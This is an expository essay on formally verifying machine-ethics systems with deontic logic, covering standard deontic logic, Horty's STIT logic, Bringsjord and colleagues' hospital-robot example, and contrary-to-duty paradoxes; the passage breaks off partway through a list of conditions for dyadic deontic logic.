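# Verifying a moral reasoning system: proof that it follows a deontic logic, and evidence that the logic is right

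## Verification, validation, safety properties and deontic logic

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies ethical reasoning by computer programs. Some researchers in the field translate an ethical theory, a professional code or a set of house rules into formulas of formal logic, build a program that reasons from the formulas about what it ought to do, and use a second piece of software to prove that the program conforms to them. The logics suited to this work are deontic logics, which extend ordinary logic with symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition. A program of this sort, called a moral reasoning system, derives what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden and chooses an action or gives a verdict accordingly.

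Formal proof is attractive because it offers certainty where mistakes can kill people. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) had hospitals and battlefields in mind when they proposed that a robot should act only if it can prove the action permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. They expressed no preference among ethical theories and left the choice of code to the human overseers. The proof takes that code as given, so it can hold even if the code is bad. Anyone who wants to trust the robot therefore needs both a proof that it follows the code and some reason, from another source, to think the code is right.

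### Verification and validation

Software engineers faced this problem long before machine ethics did, and they distinguish verification from validation. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) defines verification as establishing that a system "conforms to the specified requirements". Validation means establishing that the requirements are right for the purpose.

The owner of an online shop wants a discount on large orders, so a programmer writes a specification that takes 10 per cent off any order above £100. Someone could prove that the program subtracts exactly the right amount for every possible basket. But a basket worth £101 now costs £90.90, while one worth £99 still costs £99, so some customers just below the threshold will add items they don't need in order to pay less. The owner never wanted that. Verification cannot catch the mistake, because the program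 matches its specification, but the owner can catch it by looking at the prices or at the items customers return.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) applies verification and validation to ethical behaviour and adds specification as an earlier step. Designers first specify what the system should do in given circumstances, then verify that it does so, then validate that these requirements are what the end-users want. For validation, the paper mentions regulators' standards and customer satisfaction. The comparison with the shop fits less well here, because the shop owner has the authority to say what the discount is for. No customer or regulator has that kind of authority over right and wrong, and a whole town can be content with an unjust rule.

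As Dennis and Fisher point out, researchers would most like to verify that the system always does the right thing. Many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, so nobody can write that requirement in a form a computer could check, and they verify narrower requirements instead.

### Safety properties

Often the narrower requirement is a prohibition, which computer scientists treat as a safety property. The exact definition comes from work on programs that run several processes at once. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, each of which follows from the one before by a single step. (If the program stops, its last state repeats for ever.) A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. A property P is a safety property if it meets this condition:

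If a run σ is not in P, then there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ is in P.

Any violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The first i states are a finite witness, meaning that they alone are enough to prove the violation.

Suppose a care robot must never give a resident two doses of paracetamol less than four hours apart. If it gives one dose at 9:00 and another at 11:30, the log up to 11:30 shows the violation, and nothing the robot does later can undo it. This rule is a safety property. The rule "every resident who rings for help eventually gets it" is different, because help may still come however long a resident has waited, so no finite log can show a violation. Alpern and Schneider call this second type a liveness property, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety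 property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline to the second rule, so that every resident who rings gets help within ten minutes, makes it a safety property, because the log shows whether help came once the ten minutes have passed.

A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies the paracetamol rule, so prohibitions alone cannot specify what a robot should do. Calling something a safety property also doesn't imply that it matters morally. The definition requires only that the "bad thing" happen at a definite point, so "the robot never opens the curtains" is as much a safety property as the rule about doses. Alpern and Schneider thought it "naive to hope for a proof" that their formal definitions were correct, since good things and bad things "are not well-defined concepts". They offered indirect support by showing that, in a natural topology on the set of runs, the safety properties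 are exactly the closed sets and the liveness properties are exactly the dense ones. The simplicity of this match suggests that the distinction is real. But they were trying to capture an idea about computer programs, and the idea of a wrong action is much harder to capture.

### Which machines reason about ethics

Many machines behave acceptably without any moral reasoning. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes four kinds of agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount or an aircraft warning device that alerts the pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety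 of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

A moral reasoning system is an explicit agent in this scheme. A pill dispenser whose lock opens every four hours is an implicit one, because nothing inside it represents an overdose as forbidden. A robot is explicit if it holds the formula "it is forbidden to give a second dose within four hours" and reasons from it before acting. The two may behave identically and satisfy the same safety property. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents is sometimes only a matter of degree.

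Dennis and Fisher distinguish full moral agents differently, by their capacity to decide for themselves what counts as right and wrong. They conclude that because explicit systems lack this capacity, the developer or deployer has to make sure that the reasoning is ethical. The explicit design helps with this because people can read its formulas and argue about them, whereas the lock on the pill dispenser has no formulas to examine. It also adds a source of error, because someone has to write the formulas.

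### Standard deontic logic

Modern deontic logic began in 1951 with a system published by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Standard deontic logic (SDL) is a tidied version of that system and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the most cited and studied deontic logic. SDL adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic, which has symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). The formula OP means "it ought to be that P", where P is a sentence such as "the patient has water". The other notions are defined using O. P is forbidden if O¬P holds, and permitted otherwise.

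All the truths of propositional logic are axioms of SDL, and so are two principles about obligation. The first is the distribution axiom:

O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ)

If it ought to be that P brings Q with it, and P ought to be, then Q ought to be as well. The other axiom excludes conflicts:

OP → ¬O¬P

If P ought to be, then it is not the case that not-P ought to be. P and not-P are never both obligatory.

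SDL also has two rules for drawing conclusions. Modus ponens derives Q from P and P → Q. Under necessitation, if P is provable, then OP is provable. This second rule applies only to what the logic can prove without further assumptions, such as that either it is raining or it is not. Bringsjord and colleagues warn against misreading it as permitting a step from "it is raining" to "it ought to be raining". An obligation that it either rain or not rain is harmless and rather empty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians mostly accept the rule for convenience, because it places SDL in a family of logics whose mathematics they already know well.

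These principles can be explained in terms of the situations that are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual one, meaning those in which every obligation is met. OP is true if P holds in all acceptable situations, and P is permitted if it holds in at least one. The axiom against conflicts amounts to assuming that at least one acceptable situation exists, since P and not-P cannot both hold in the same situation.

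The following derivation uses all of this machinery. Let T stand for "the robot brings the tablet" and W for "the robot brings a glass of water". The care home's only rule is that the robot ought to bring both.

1. O(T ∧ W). This is the home's rule, taken as a premise.
2. (T ∧ W) → T. This is a truth of propositional logic: whoever brings both brings the tablet.
3. O((T ∧ W) → T). Necessitation applies to line 2, because line 2 is provable without the premise.
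4. O((T ∧ W) → T) → (O(T ∧ W) → OT). This is an instance of the distribution axiom.
5. O(T ∧ W) → OT. This follows from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.
6. OT. This follows from lines 1 and 5 by modus ponens. The robot ought to bring the tablet.
7. ¬O¬T. This follows from line 6 and the axiom against conflicts. Bringing the tablet is permitted.

All the ethical content entered at line 1, because SDL by itself makes nothing obligatory except logical truths. Bringsjord and colleagues define a deontic logic as one that "formalizes an ethical code", which covers both the general rules for reasoning with "ought" and the particular obligations that a hospital or an army adds as premises. It is useful to distinguish the two because either can be wrong. The premises may state the wrong obligations, and the logic itself may be flawed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts necessitation and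 both axioms about obligation as contestable, and SDL has well-known paradoxes in which reasonable premises lead to unacceptable conclusions. A further limitation for robots is that the operator O applies to states of affairs, so an SDL formula has no place for the agent who is supposed to bring them about.

### Theorem provers, model checkers and countermodels

A theorem prover is software that finds proofs in a formal logic or checks proofs that a person has written. Some provers search without help. With others, such as Isabelle/HOL, a person typically guides the argument and the machine checks every step. Bringsjord and colleagues give a small example. The premises are that Mary loves Tom and that love is symmetric, meaning that whoever loves someone is loved in return. The proof assumes that Tom does not love Mary, derives a contradiction, and concludes that he does. The checking program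 accepts the proof and prints the result as a theorem, even though the second premise is false. A prover guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true.

A model checker works on behaviour. It takes a model of the system, which describes the states the system can be in and the steps between them, and a property to test. It then goes through every possible run of the model. For the paracetamol rule, a crude model might record how many whole hours have passed since the last dose (0, 1, 2, 3, or 4 and more), whether the resident is asking for a tablet, and whether the robot is holding one. That makes twenty states, and the software visits every one the robot can reach. If a run breaks the rule, the checker outputs the sequence of steps that led there, which is the finite witness that the safety property was violated. If no run breaks it, the rule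 is guaranteed to hold throughout the model, whereas testing fifty situations guarantees nothing about a fifty-first. The guarantee applies to the robot only so far as the model resembles it. Charisi and colleagues expect that fully formal verification of complete, complex systems will remain unrealistic, partly because of their size and partly because they contain components, such as learned ones, that do not work by explicit rules. Researchers can still verify the core that makes the decisions, and the properties they check there can include ethical rules.

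To show that a conclusion does not follow, one needs a countermodel, which is a situation where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. For example, OT (the robot ought to bring the tablet) does not imply T (the robot brings it). Suppose the robot leaves the tablet in the kitchen, and in the only acceptable situation it brings the tablet. Then OT is true and T is false, so T cannot be proved from OT. Programs called model finders search for countermodels automatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* gives a subtler example, O(OP → P), or roughly "it ought to be that obligations are met". This formula cannot be proved in SDL, although it sounds like a truism. Take three situations, i, j and k, where only j is acceptable from i and only k is acceptable from j. Suppose P is true in k and false in j. Then P is obligatory in j but does not hold there,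 so OP → P is false in j. Since j is acceptable from i, O(OP → P) is false in i. A countermodel can be more useful to a designer than a proof, because it gives a concrete case that the formulas do not exclude.

Bringsjord and colleagues trust proof more than testing because, they argue, a program can succeed in every trial and still fail the next time. Moor instead recommended judging a robot's ethical competence as people judge a human's, by comparing its decisions with human ones or by asking it for justifications. He thought the justifications more telling because humans so often disagree about the decisions. His method covers only the cases that somebody tries, and a justification can be persuasive but mistaken. However, it compares the robot's verdicts with someone's moral judgement, which a proof from the robot's own formulas does not do, even though the proof covers every case to which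 the formulas apply.

### Four questions

A moral reasoning system can go wrong in four separate places, and there is a question for each:

1. Does the program follow the formulas?
2. Do the formulas express the intended theory?
3. Is the theory right?
4. Are the facts fed in correct?

Suppose the managers of a care home hold that a robot ought to bring residents whatever they ask for, unless it would harm the resident who asked. A programmer lists dangerous objects (knives, matches, bleach) and writes a formula: if a resident asks for something that is not on the list, it ought to be that the robot brings it. A model checker confirms that the robot obeys the formula in every state. Then a resident with diabetes asks for a kilo of toffee. Toffee is not on the list, so the robot brings it. The robot has obeyed the formula, but the formula does not express the managers' theory, which makes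 an exception for anything that would harm the resident, not just for the objects on the list.

The programmer rewrites the formula so that harm depends on the medical condition of the person who asks. The formula now expresses exactly what the managers had in mind. The next resident asks for her neighbour's private letters. The letters won't harm her, so the robot fetches them, as both the formula and the theory require. This time the theory is at fault, because it leaves out everyone except the resident making the request.

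The managers extend the theory to protect other people, and the programmer changes the formula to match. Even if the program, formula and theory are now all correct, a false database entry can still put someone in danger. For example, if a nurse types one man's peanut allergy into another man's record, the allergic man's own record lists no allergy, and the robot brings him peanut biscuits when he asks for them.

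Provers and model checkers can answer the first question. They help with the second by deriving consequences of the formulas that people can compare with what they meant. People have to supply moral argument or another kind of evidence for the third, and the fourth depends on sensors and record-keeping. The same four questions are the test for every system discussed below, from the hospital robots of 2006 to the language models of 2026.

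## Hospital robots that act only on a proof of permissibility

Bringsjord and colleagues require a robot's software to prove an action permissible before the robot performs it. Human overseers first choose an ethical code, which may be utilitarian (judging actions by their effects on everyone's welfare), Kantian, or based on divine commands. The code also includes rules for the workplace, such as a list of medical procedures forbidden in a given context. The overseers can mix theories, for instance by applying utilitarianism to painkiller doses and strict duties to mercy killing. Logicians then translate the code into a deontic logic, and programmers build the logic's rules of proof into the software.

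The robot also needs formulas with no ethical content. Some state general truths, such as the order of moments in time, and others describe the robot's workplace, including the hospital's floor plan. If the software cannot reach a verdict, the robot stops while human overseers work on the problem with an interactive prover. The overseers must be able to read the proofs, so the paper recommends natural deduction, a style in which one makes a supposition and works out what follows, as mathematicians do.

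Bringsjord (2006) puts the case for proof over testing most bluntly in the slides of a talk, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." Enumerative induction means inferring from a run of successes that the next case will also succeed. The paper adds that logic has a long record of success in computer science, and that ethicists already state their theories in sentences and argue from one sentence to another. That makes logic a natural medium for ethics, although ethicists still disagree about which theory is right.

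### A logic of agents and choices

Because standard deontic logic leaves out the agent, the paper uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed and the logician Yuko Murakami axiomatised in 2004. It has two operators that matter here. For a robot called R1, they are:

- Δ₁P: R1 sees to it that P.
- ⊖₁P: R1 ought to see to it that P.

*Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) explains what makes such formulas true. At any moment an agent has several choices, and each leaves open a set of possible futures, because the result also depends on chance and on other agents. The agent sees to it that P if P holds in every future that its choice leaves open. Each future also has a value. Choice A dominates choice B if, whatever the other agents do, none of A's possible futures is worse than any of B's, and the reverse does not hold. A choice is optimal if no other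 choice dominates it, and the agent ought to see to it that P if every optimal choice guarantees P.

In *Agency and obligation*, Horty (1996) argued that this analysis is better than one that equates an agent's duties with what it would do in an ideal state of affairs. Suppose a robot can give a patient one of two painkillers. The new one removes either all of the pain or none of it, and the usual one always helps a little. In the best future, the robot gives the new drug and it works. If only the best futures count as acceptable, it ought to be that the robot gives the new drug. But neither choice dominates the other, so in Horty's logic the robot is not obliged to give it.

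In *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, Murakami (2007) reports that her axioms are complete (they prove every formula that holds in all models of the logic) and that the logic is decidable (a mechanical procedure can settle whether any given formula is provable). Her proof also shows that every consistent formula has a finite model in which each future is worth either 0 or 1, so finer grades of value don't change what the logic can prove.

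In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello encoded rules of proof for Horty's logic in Athena, an interactive prover. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, call this an important first step towards automating such logics. (STIT stands for "seeing to it that".) The encoding let people check proofs by machine, but it did not include a search procedure that was certain to stop, or explain to the user why a search had failed. Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm always stops, and it returns either a proof of the formula or a countermodel that explains why there is no proof.

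### Two robots and two patients

The paper's example is set in an intensive care unit in 2020, which was fourteen years away at the time. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in fair condition whose extreme pain only a very expensive drug can control. Each robot could do something terrible. R1 could switch off the life support, without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will soon die without them (the action *term*). R2 could hold back the pain medication to save the hospital money (the action *delay*).

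Four ethical codes are candidates for governing the robots:

- J, a harsh utilitarian code: J → ⊖₁term. R1 ought to end the life support.
- O, closer to common sense: O → ⊖₂¬delay. R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not delayed.
- J*, which extends J to the other robot: J* → J, and J* → ⊖₂delay.
- O*, which extends O to the other robot: O* → O, and O* → ⊖₁¬term.

The code O is unrelated to the operator O of standard deontic logic. In the paper's English version of J*, R1 ought to delay the drug, but in the formula it is R2. The slip is harmless, but a prover could not have caught it, because provers receive only the formula.

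People also rank the four possible outcomes, with plus and minus signs for good and bad and exclamation marks for emphasis:

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! (best) | − (bad) |
| R1 ends life support | −! (very bad) | −!! (worst) |

Each cell stands for a formula. The one for the best outcome is (Δ₁¬term ∧ Δ₂¬delay) → (+!!). The last ingredient is what the paper calls the "natural and key assumption" that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations. For either robot, with the subscripts left out:

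⊖(⊖P) → ΔP

The overseers can now ask, for each code in turn, whether the best outcome is provable from it. The answer is no for J, O and J*, and yes for O*. The proof for O* runs as follows:

1. O*. This is the supposition.
2. O. This follows from line 1, because O* includes O.
3. ⊖₂¬delay. This follows from line 2.
4. ⊖₁¬term. This follows from line 1.
5. Δ₁¬term ∧ Δ₂¬delay. The assumption about stringent obligations is supposed to give this from lines 3 and 4.
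6. (+!!). This follows from line 5 and the ranking.

The answer "no" means only that no proof exists. Under O, R2 gives the drug, but no rule covers R1, so it may or may not leave the life support on. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best result is possible only under O*. Strictly, O* is the only one of the four codes that guarantees it.

The queries compare whole codes, whereas the original proposal has a robot look for a proof before each action. A robot that followed the proposal would be safer under O than the query suggests. R1 could not prove from O that ending the life support is permissible, so it would have to leave the machine running and consult a human.

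### The ranking already contains the answer

The computer selects O* because people ranked the outcome that O* guarantees highest. Suppose an administrator thinks that five lives outweigh one and that the money matters more than the pain, and therefore swaps the labels +!! and −!!. The same four queries would then select J*, by a proof with the same number of steps, and the prover would report no error. Bringsjord and colleagues write that "we certainly don't want" robots to disconnect patients for their organs, and they hope that the overseers have required O*. They made this moral judgement before anyone ran the prover.

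In Horty's semantics, the obligations in O* follow from the ranking of outcomes. The four outcomes can be given the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. If R2 gives the drug, R1 achieves 4 by keeping the life support on and 2 by ending it. If R2 delays the drug, R1 achieves 3 and 1 respectively. Keeping the life support on therefore dominates ending it. Giving the drug also dominates delaying it, by 4 to 3 if R1 keeps the life support on and by 2 to 1 if R1 ends it. The logic then yields ⊖₁¬term and ⊖₂¬delay, which are exactly the obligations in O*. Anyone who accepts the ranking as the measure of value has already accepted those obligations, so the successful query gives no independent reason to prefer O*.

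The paper does not connect the ranking to the values in Horty's semantics. It uses plus and minus signs instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that outcomes have to be measured by utility. This keeps the example neutral between ethical theories, but it means that no formula connects the robots' obligations to how good the outcomes are.

### Do the robots do what they ought?

The step from lines 3 and 4 to line 5 has a gap. The codes yield obligations with one "ought", such as ⊖₁¬term, but the assumption covers only obligations with two, such as that R1 ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that the life support stays on. A footnote in the paper distinguishes the two kinds with an example in which an ordinary obligation might require you to arrive at a meeting on time, while a more demanding one would require you to make sure that you have that obligation. On that reading, the codes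 impose only ordinary obligations, and the proof stops at line 4.

In the semantics of the logic, the single "ought", ⊖₁¬term, is equivalent to the double "ought", ⊖₁(⊖₁¬term). What R1 ought to do depends on which of its choices are optimal, and this is the same whichever choice R1 goes on to make. In the models that Lyon and van Berkel define, a formula that begins with "ought" is therefore true in all the futures open at a given moment or in none of them. If ⊖₁¬term is true, it is true in every future open at that moment, including all those that R1's optimal choices leave open. Every optimal choice therefore guarantees it, which is what ⊖₁(⊖₁¬term) means. Conversely, if ⊖₁(⊖₁¬term) is true, then ⊖₁¬term is true in the futures that the optimal choices leave open. There is at least one such future, so ⊖₁¬term is true in all the futures open at that moment.

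This repairs the proof, but it removes the distinction between ordinary and stringent obligations. The assumption now amounts to ⊖P → ΔP, so the example assumes perfect compliance, in which a robot sees to everything it ought to see to.

Horty's logic cannot prove the assumption in the hospital example. Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that the assumption is provable because it has the same form as a well-known theorem about necessity: if P is possibly necessary, then P is necessary. That theorem has "necessary" on both sides, and its nearest counterpart in Horty's logic is ⊖(⊖P) → ⊖P, which is provable but leaves open what the agent will do. The assumption ends with "sees to it" where the counterpart has "ought", and a small countermodel shows that this version can be false. Suppose R2 has two choices with one future each: giving the drug, worth 1, and delaying it, worth 0. Giving the drug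 is the only optimal choice, so in both futures R2 ought to give it, and the double "ought" holds too. In the future where R2 delays the drug, the assumption is false because the double "ought" holds but R2 does not give the drug.

Lyon and van Berkel describe a similar case, in which a cyclist in London ought to ride on the left, could do so, and rides on the right. Shea-Blymyer treats the possibility of violation as part of what a norm is. A self-driving car with failed brakes breaks the rule about stop signs, but the rule still applies to it. Horty's logic guarantees only that agents can do what they ought to do. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) formulates this principle as the requirement that an agent with an obligation have a choice that would fulfil it. Even this guarantee has an odd effect in the hospital. If the pharmacy runs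 out of the drug, R2 has no choice that guarantees pain relief, so ⊖₂¬delay is false. The ethical code O implies ⊖₂¬delay, so O is false as well.

The proof therefore shows that if O* is in force and the robots always do what they ought, they will bring about the outcome that people ranked first. It assumes that the program follows the formulas, although a proof is well suited to show this. One can defend the assumption as a design requirement, because the general proposal demands that robots perform their obligatory actions, and engineers could try to meet that demand by verifying the robot's control program. But the hospital example has no control program to verify. This makes the example a weaker argument against testing, since the objection to testing was that past success cannot guarantee future behaviour, and the proof simply assumes that behaviour.

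The assumption causes a further problem if it is false. Suppose R1 malfunctions under O* and ends the life support, and a nurse enters this fact into the system. The formulas then imply both that the life support is off and that it is on. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the prover could derive (+!!), the best outcome, even though the patient has died.

### Limits the paper admits

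Bringsjord and colleagues also acknowledge that humans will sometimes fail in their duties and that the robots working beside them will have to cope with the results, but the proposal does not cover what a robot should do once someone has acted wrongly. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic can produce contradictions in such situations.

Speed is another difficulty, because proofs take longer to find in more expressive logics. The hospital example needs only a simple language, but Asimov's first law, which forbids any robot to injure any human, requires formulas that generalise over all robots, humans and states of affairs. The paper estimates that a complete set of formulas for a workplace would contain at most four million, and judges that software of the time could reason over that many quickly enough.

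They also concede that the method is useless where humans cannot formulate a code. They recommend that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. This advice is sensible, but it excludes only codes that nobody can state clearly, so it does not exclude J*, which is perfectly clear.

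### The deontic cognitive event calculus

The group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute later developed a much richer system, the deontic cognitive event calculus. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) describes its language, which represents events and their times and has operators for what agents perceive, know, believe, desire, intend and say to one another. Obligations are conditional. The formula O(a, t, φ, α) means roughly that at time t agent a ought to perform action α if φ holds. A designer can therefore write a separate duty for when someone has already done wrong.

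For speed, the group designed a stack of reasoning layers for a robot. A fast, shallow layer examines each situation and passes on those that seem to need ethical deliberation. The next layer looks for a similar case that the robot has already decided. If that fails, the robot turns to the calculus itself, and finally to a version that also handles counterfactual statements.

In the calculus, compliance now depends on what the agent believes. By one rule, an agent knows that it intends to perform α if it believes that φ holds, believes that it ought to perform α when φ holds, and does have that obligation. This is more realistic than the assumption in the hospital example, since a robot that is unaware of its duty need not act on it. Other rules allow inferences from intending an action to perceiving oneself perform it, from perceiving something to knowing it, and from knowing something to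 its being true. Together, the rules imply that an agent will carry out a duty if it correctly believes that it has the duty and believes that the duty applies now. This is in tension with the group's own work on akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do, which they think could afflict a badly engineered robot. Under these rules, a robot can be akratic only if it is mistaken about its duty or does not believe that the condition for it holds.

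*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) later proposed software that locks a gun if firing it would be wrong. The group tested the idea in two simulations with ShadowProver, an automated prover it had built. In one, an attacker tries to use a rifle on innocent people, and the prover took less than a second on a laptop to show that the gun must lock. In the other, someone shoots the attacker to save four police officers, and the prover took three seconds to show that the gun must not lock. This second proof used the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle that permits some harmful acts done for a good end. Both proofs were fast, but the problems were small. To make such controls hard to remove, the group proposes building them into hardware that hackers cannot alter.

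The ethical theory is still an assumption, as it was in 2006, and the paper calls it "presumed". The main premise forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals, unless double effect provides an exception. Someone "prevents" another person from achieving a goal if they know that the person wants and intends to achieve it, know that a certain action will block it, and perform that action. A shopper who takes the last loaf of bread, knowing that the next person in the queue came for it, meets this definition. The premise gives the right verdict on the gunman, but it would also forbid many ordinary actions unless double effect excused them.

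The facts are harder to supply in these cases than in the hospital. Software that guards a gun has to determine what the person holding it intends, and no sensor measures intentions directly. When several machines report their observations, the reports may also conflict. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) addresses such conflicts by assigning an "adjudicator" agent to weigh the reports and then solve the ethical problem.

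## Paradoxes of obligation as tests of a deontic logic

Chisholm's objection to standard deontic logic concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone breaks another obligation. For example, a company that collects data illegally may have a duty to erase the data. His argument shows that we can find out a deontic logic is wrong by writing down premises that could plainly all be true and using the logic to derive something that plainly doesn't follow from them.

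### The surgeon who does not operate

Bringsjord and colleagues retell Chisholm's paradox with a surgeon called Jones. Let s stand for "Jones performs a life-saving operation" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate". There are four premises:

1. Os. Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
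4. ¬s. Jones doesn't operate.

Nothing in this story is impossible, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that it has happened in some hospital. But SDL derives a contradiction from it:

5. O(s → t) → (Os → Ot). This is an instance of the distribution axiom.
6. Os → Ot. This follows from lines 2 and 5 by modus ponens.
7. Ot. This follows from lines 1 and 6. Jones ought to tell the patient.
8. O¬t. This follows from lines 3 and 4. Jones ought not to tell the patient.
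9. Ot → ¬O¬t. This is an instance of the axiom against conflicts.
10. ¬O¬t. This follows from lines 7 and 9, and it contradicts line 8.

Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a robot that used SDL to reason about this hospital could prove that any action is permissible, including switching off a patient's life support.

Line 2 has the "if" inside the obligation and line 3 has it outside. Writing them in the same form removes the contradiction, but it makes one of them follow from another line, whereas none of the four English sentences follows from the others. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from Os alone, because s → (¬s → ¬t) is a truth of propositional logic. Os also implies O(¬s → t) for the same reason, so the new line 3 gives no reason to prefer silence to telling. If line 2 becomes s → Ot instead, it follows from ¬s alone, because propositional logic counts an "if"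 sentence as true whenever its first part is false.

*Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) quotes the legal theorist Jaap Hage's diagnosis that people use deontic logic both to describe what is ideally the case and to work out what to do in the real world. In the ideal case Jones operates and tells the patient, which gives line 7. In the real world he isn't going to operate and should not say that he will, which gives line 8. SDL has only one operator for both uses, and Hage doubts that a single logic can serve both purposes unless it keeps them in separate parts.

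### The gentle murderer and the burnt letter

James Forrester published a sharper version of the problem in 1984. Suppose Smith ought not to kill his neighbour (O¬k), but if he does kill him, he ought to do it gently (k → Og). Smith does kill him (k), so he ought to kill him gently (Og). Killing gently is a way of killing, so g → k is a logical truth. Necessitation gives O(g → k), and distribution then lets us infer from Og that Smith ought to kill his neighbour (Ok). This conclusion is unacceptable even without the contradiction between Ok and O¬k. The mistake is to infer that Smith ought to do something because it is logically implied by something else he ought to do.

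The same step produces an older paradox, which the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941. Suppose you ought to post a letter. "You post the letter" implies "you post the letter or you burn it", so in SDL you ought to post it or burn it. A robot that considered only this second obligation and looked for the easiest way to meet it might burn the letter.

Defenders of SDL reply that the derived obligation to post or burn the letter is harmless. Anyone who burns the letter still breaks the original obligation to post it, and a robot that meets all its obligations will post it. On their reading, the formula means only that the letter is posted or burnt in every acceptable situation. Critics object that this isn't what people mean when they tell someone what to do. The computer can confirm that the inference is valid in SDL, but it can't settle which side is right about the word "ought".

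If we banned the step, we could no longer infer that a robot ought to bring a tablet from the fact that it ought to bring a tablet and a glass of water. Most people want to keep that inference and drop the one about the letter, although both have the same form in SDL.

### Can obligations conflict?

Chisholm's contradiction depends on line 9. Without the axiom against conflicts, lines 7 and 8 would only give Jones two obligations he can't both meet. Bringsjord and colleagues call this axiom "intuitively self-evident", yet their requirement that robots perform every obligatory action makes an exception for "ties and conflicts among available actions".

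Ordinary logic alone doesn't rule out Ot and O¬t both being true, because the negation of Ot is ¬Ot. Whether both can be true is a moral question. Kjos-Hanssen gives the example of James, who has proposed to both Alice and Beatrice and been accepted by both, but can't marry both. If James ought to keep each promise, and no acceptable situation has him marrying both women, then SDL derives that he ought to marry Beatrice and ought not to. Since SDL doesn't allow conflicting obligations, it implies that at least one of the two obligations doesn't exist, regardless of what James promised or to whom.

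Some philosophers think that genuine dilemmas of this kind occur. Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that someone who makes the best choice in such a case can still reasonably regret what they failed to do. Whichever woman James marries, he owes the other an apology, and this is easiest to explain if he had an obligation to her. Ruth Barcan Marcus added in 1980 that a conflict doesn't show that the underlying principles are inconsistent. James could have obeyed the principle "Keep your promises" if he had proposed to only one of the women.

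Their opponents think an obligation has to be something a person can act on. If James ought to keep both promises, he ought to do something impossible. They distinguish a prima facie duty, which counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed, from what a person ought to do all things considered. On this view, James has two prima facie duties but only one obligation all things considered. If the two promises weigh the same, he ought to marry one woman or the other, and his regret is a fitting response to the prima facie duty he could not fulfil.

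This is a reasonable defence of the axiom, but it restricts what O can mean. The rules in a hospital's code ("relieve pain", "obey the patient's wishes") are mostly prima facie duties, so a designer who writes them with O has misused the operator. The designer needs a way to weigh the rules first, and SDL doesn't supply one. Even someone who denies that genuine dilemmas exist has a practical reason to want a logic that tolerates conflicts, because people make mistakes when they write rulebooks, and in SDL a single clash between two rules makes every conclusion provable.

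A logic that allows dilemmas has to weaken some other rule as well as delete the axiom. Suppose both OP and O¬P hold. The formula P → (¬P → Q) is a truth of propositional logic for any Q, so necessitation and two uses of the distribution axiom give OQ. If Q is "James robs a bank", then James is obliged to rob a bank.

### Obligations that depend on a condition

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* groups the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the obligation operator, the word "if", or the treatment of agents or time. José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic deontic logic (DDL), first proposed in the 1990s, is the solution that matters most for later work on machines. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) sets out the version that theorem provers now use.

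The basic formula of DDL is O(A/B), which means that A ought to be the case given B. It is a single operator with two places, so it doesn't combine O with the → of propositional logic. Its meaning comes from a function called ob. A context is a set of possible situations, and for each context ob gives a list of what is obligatory there. O(A/B) is true if A is on the list for the context that contains all the situations where B holds. The function has to meet five conditions:

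1. Nothing impossible is ever obligatory.
2. Whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on the situations in that context.
3. If several things are obligatory in a context and can all be true together there, then it is obligatory that they all be true.
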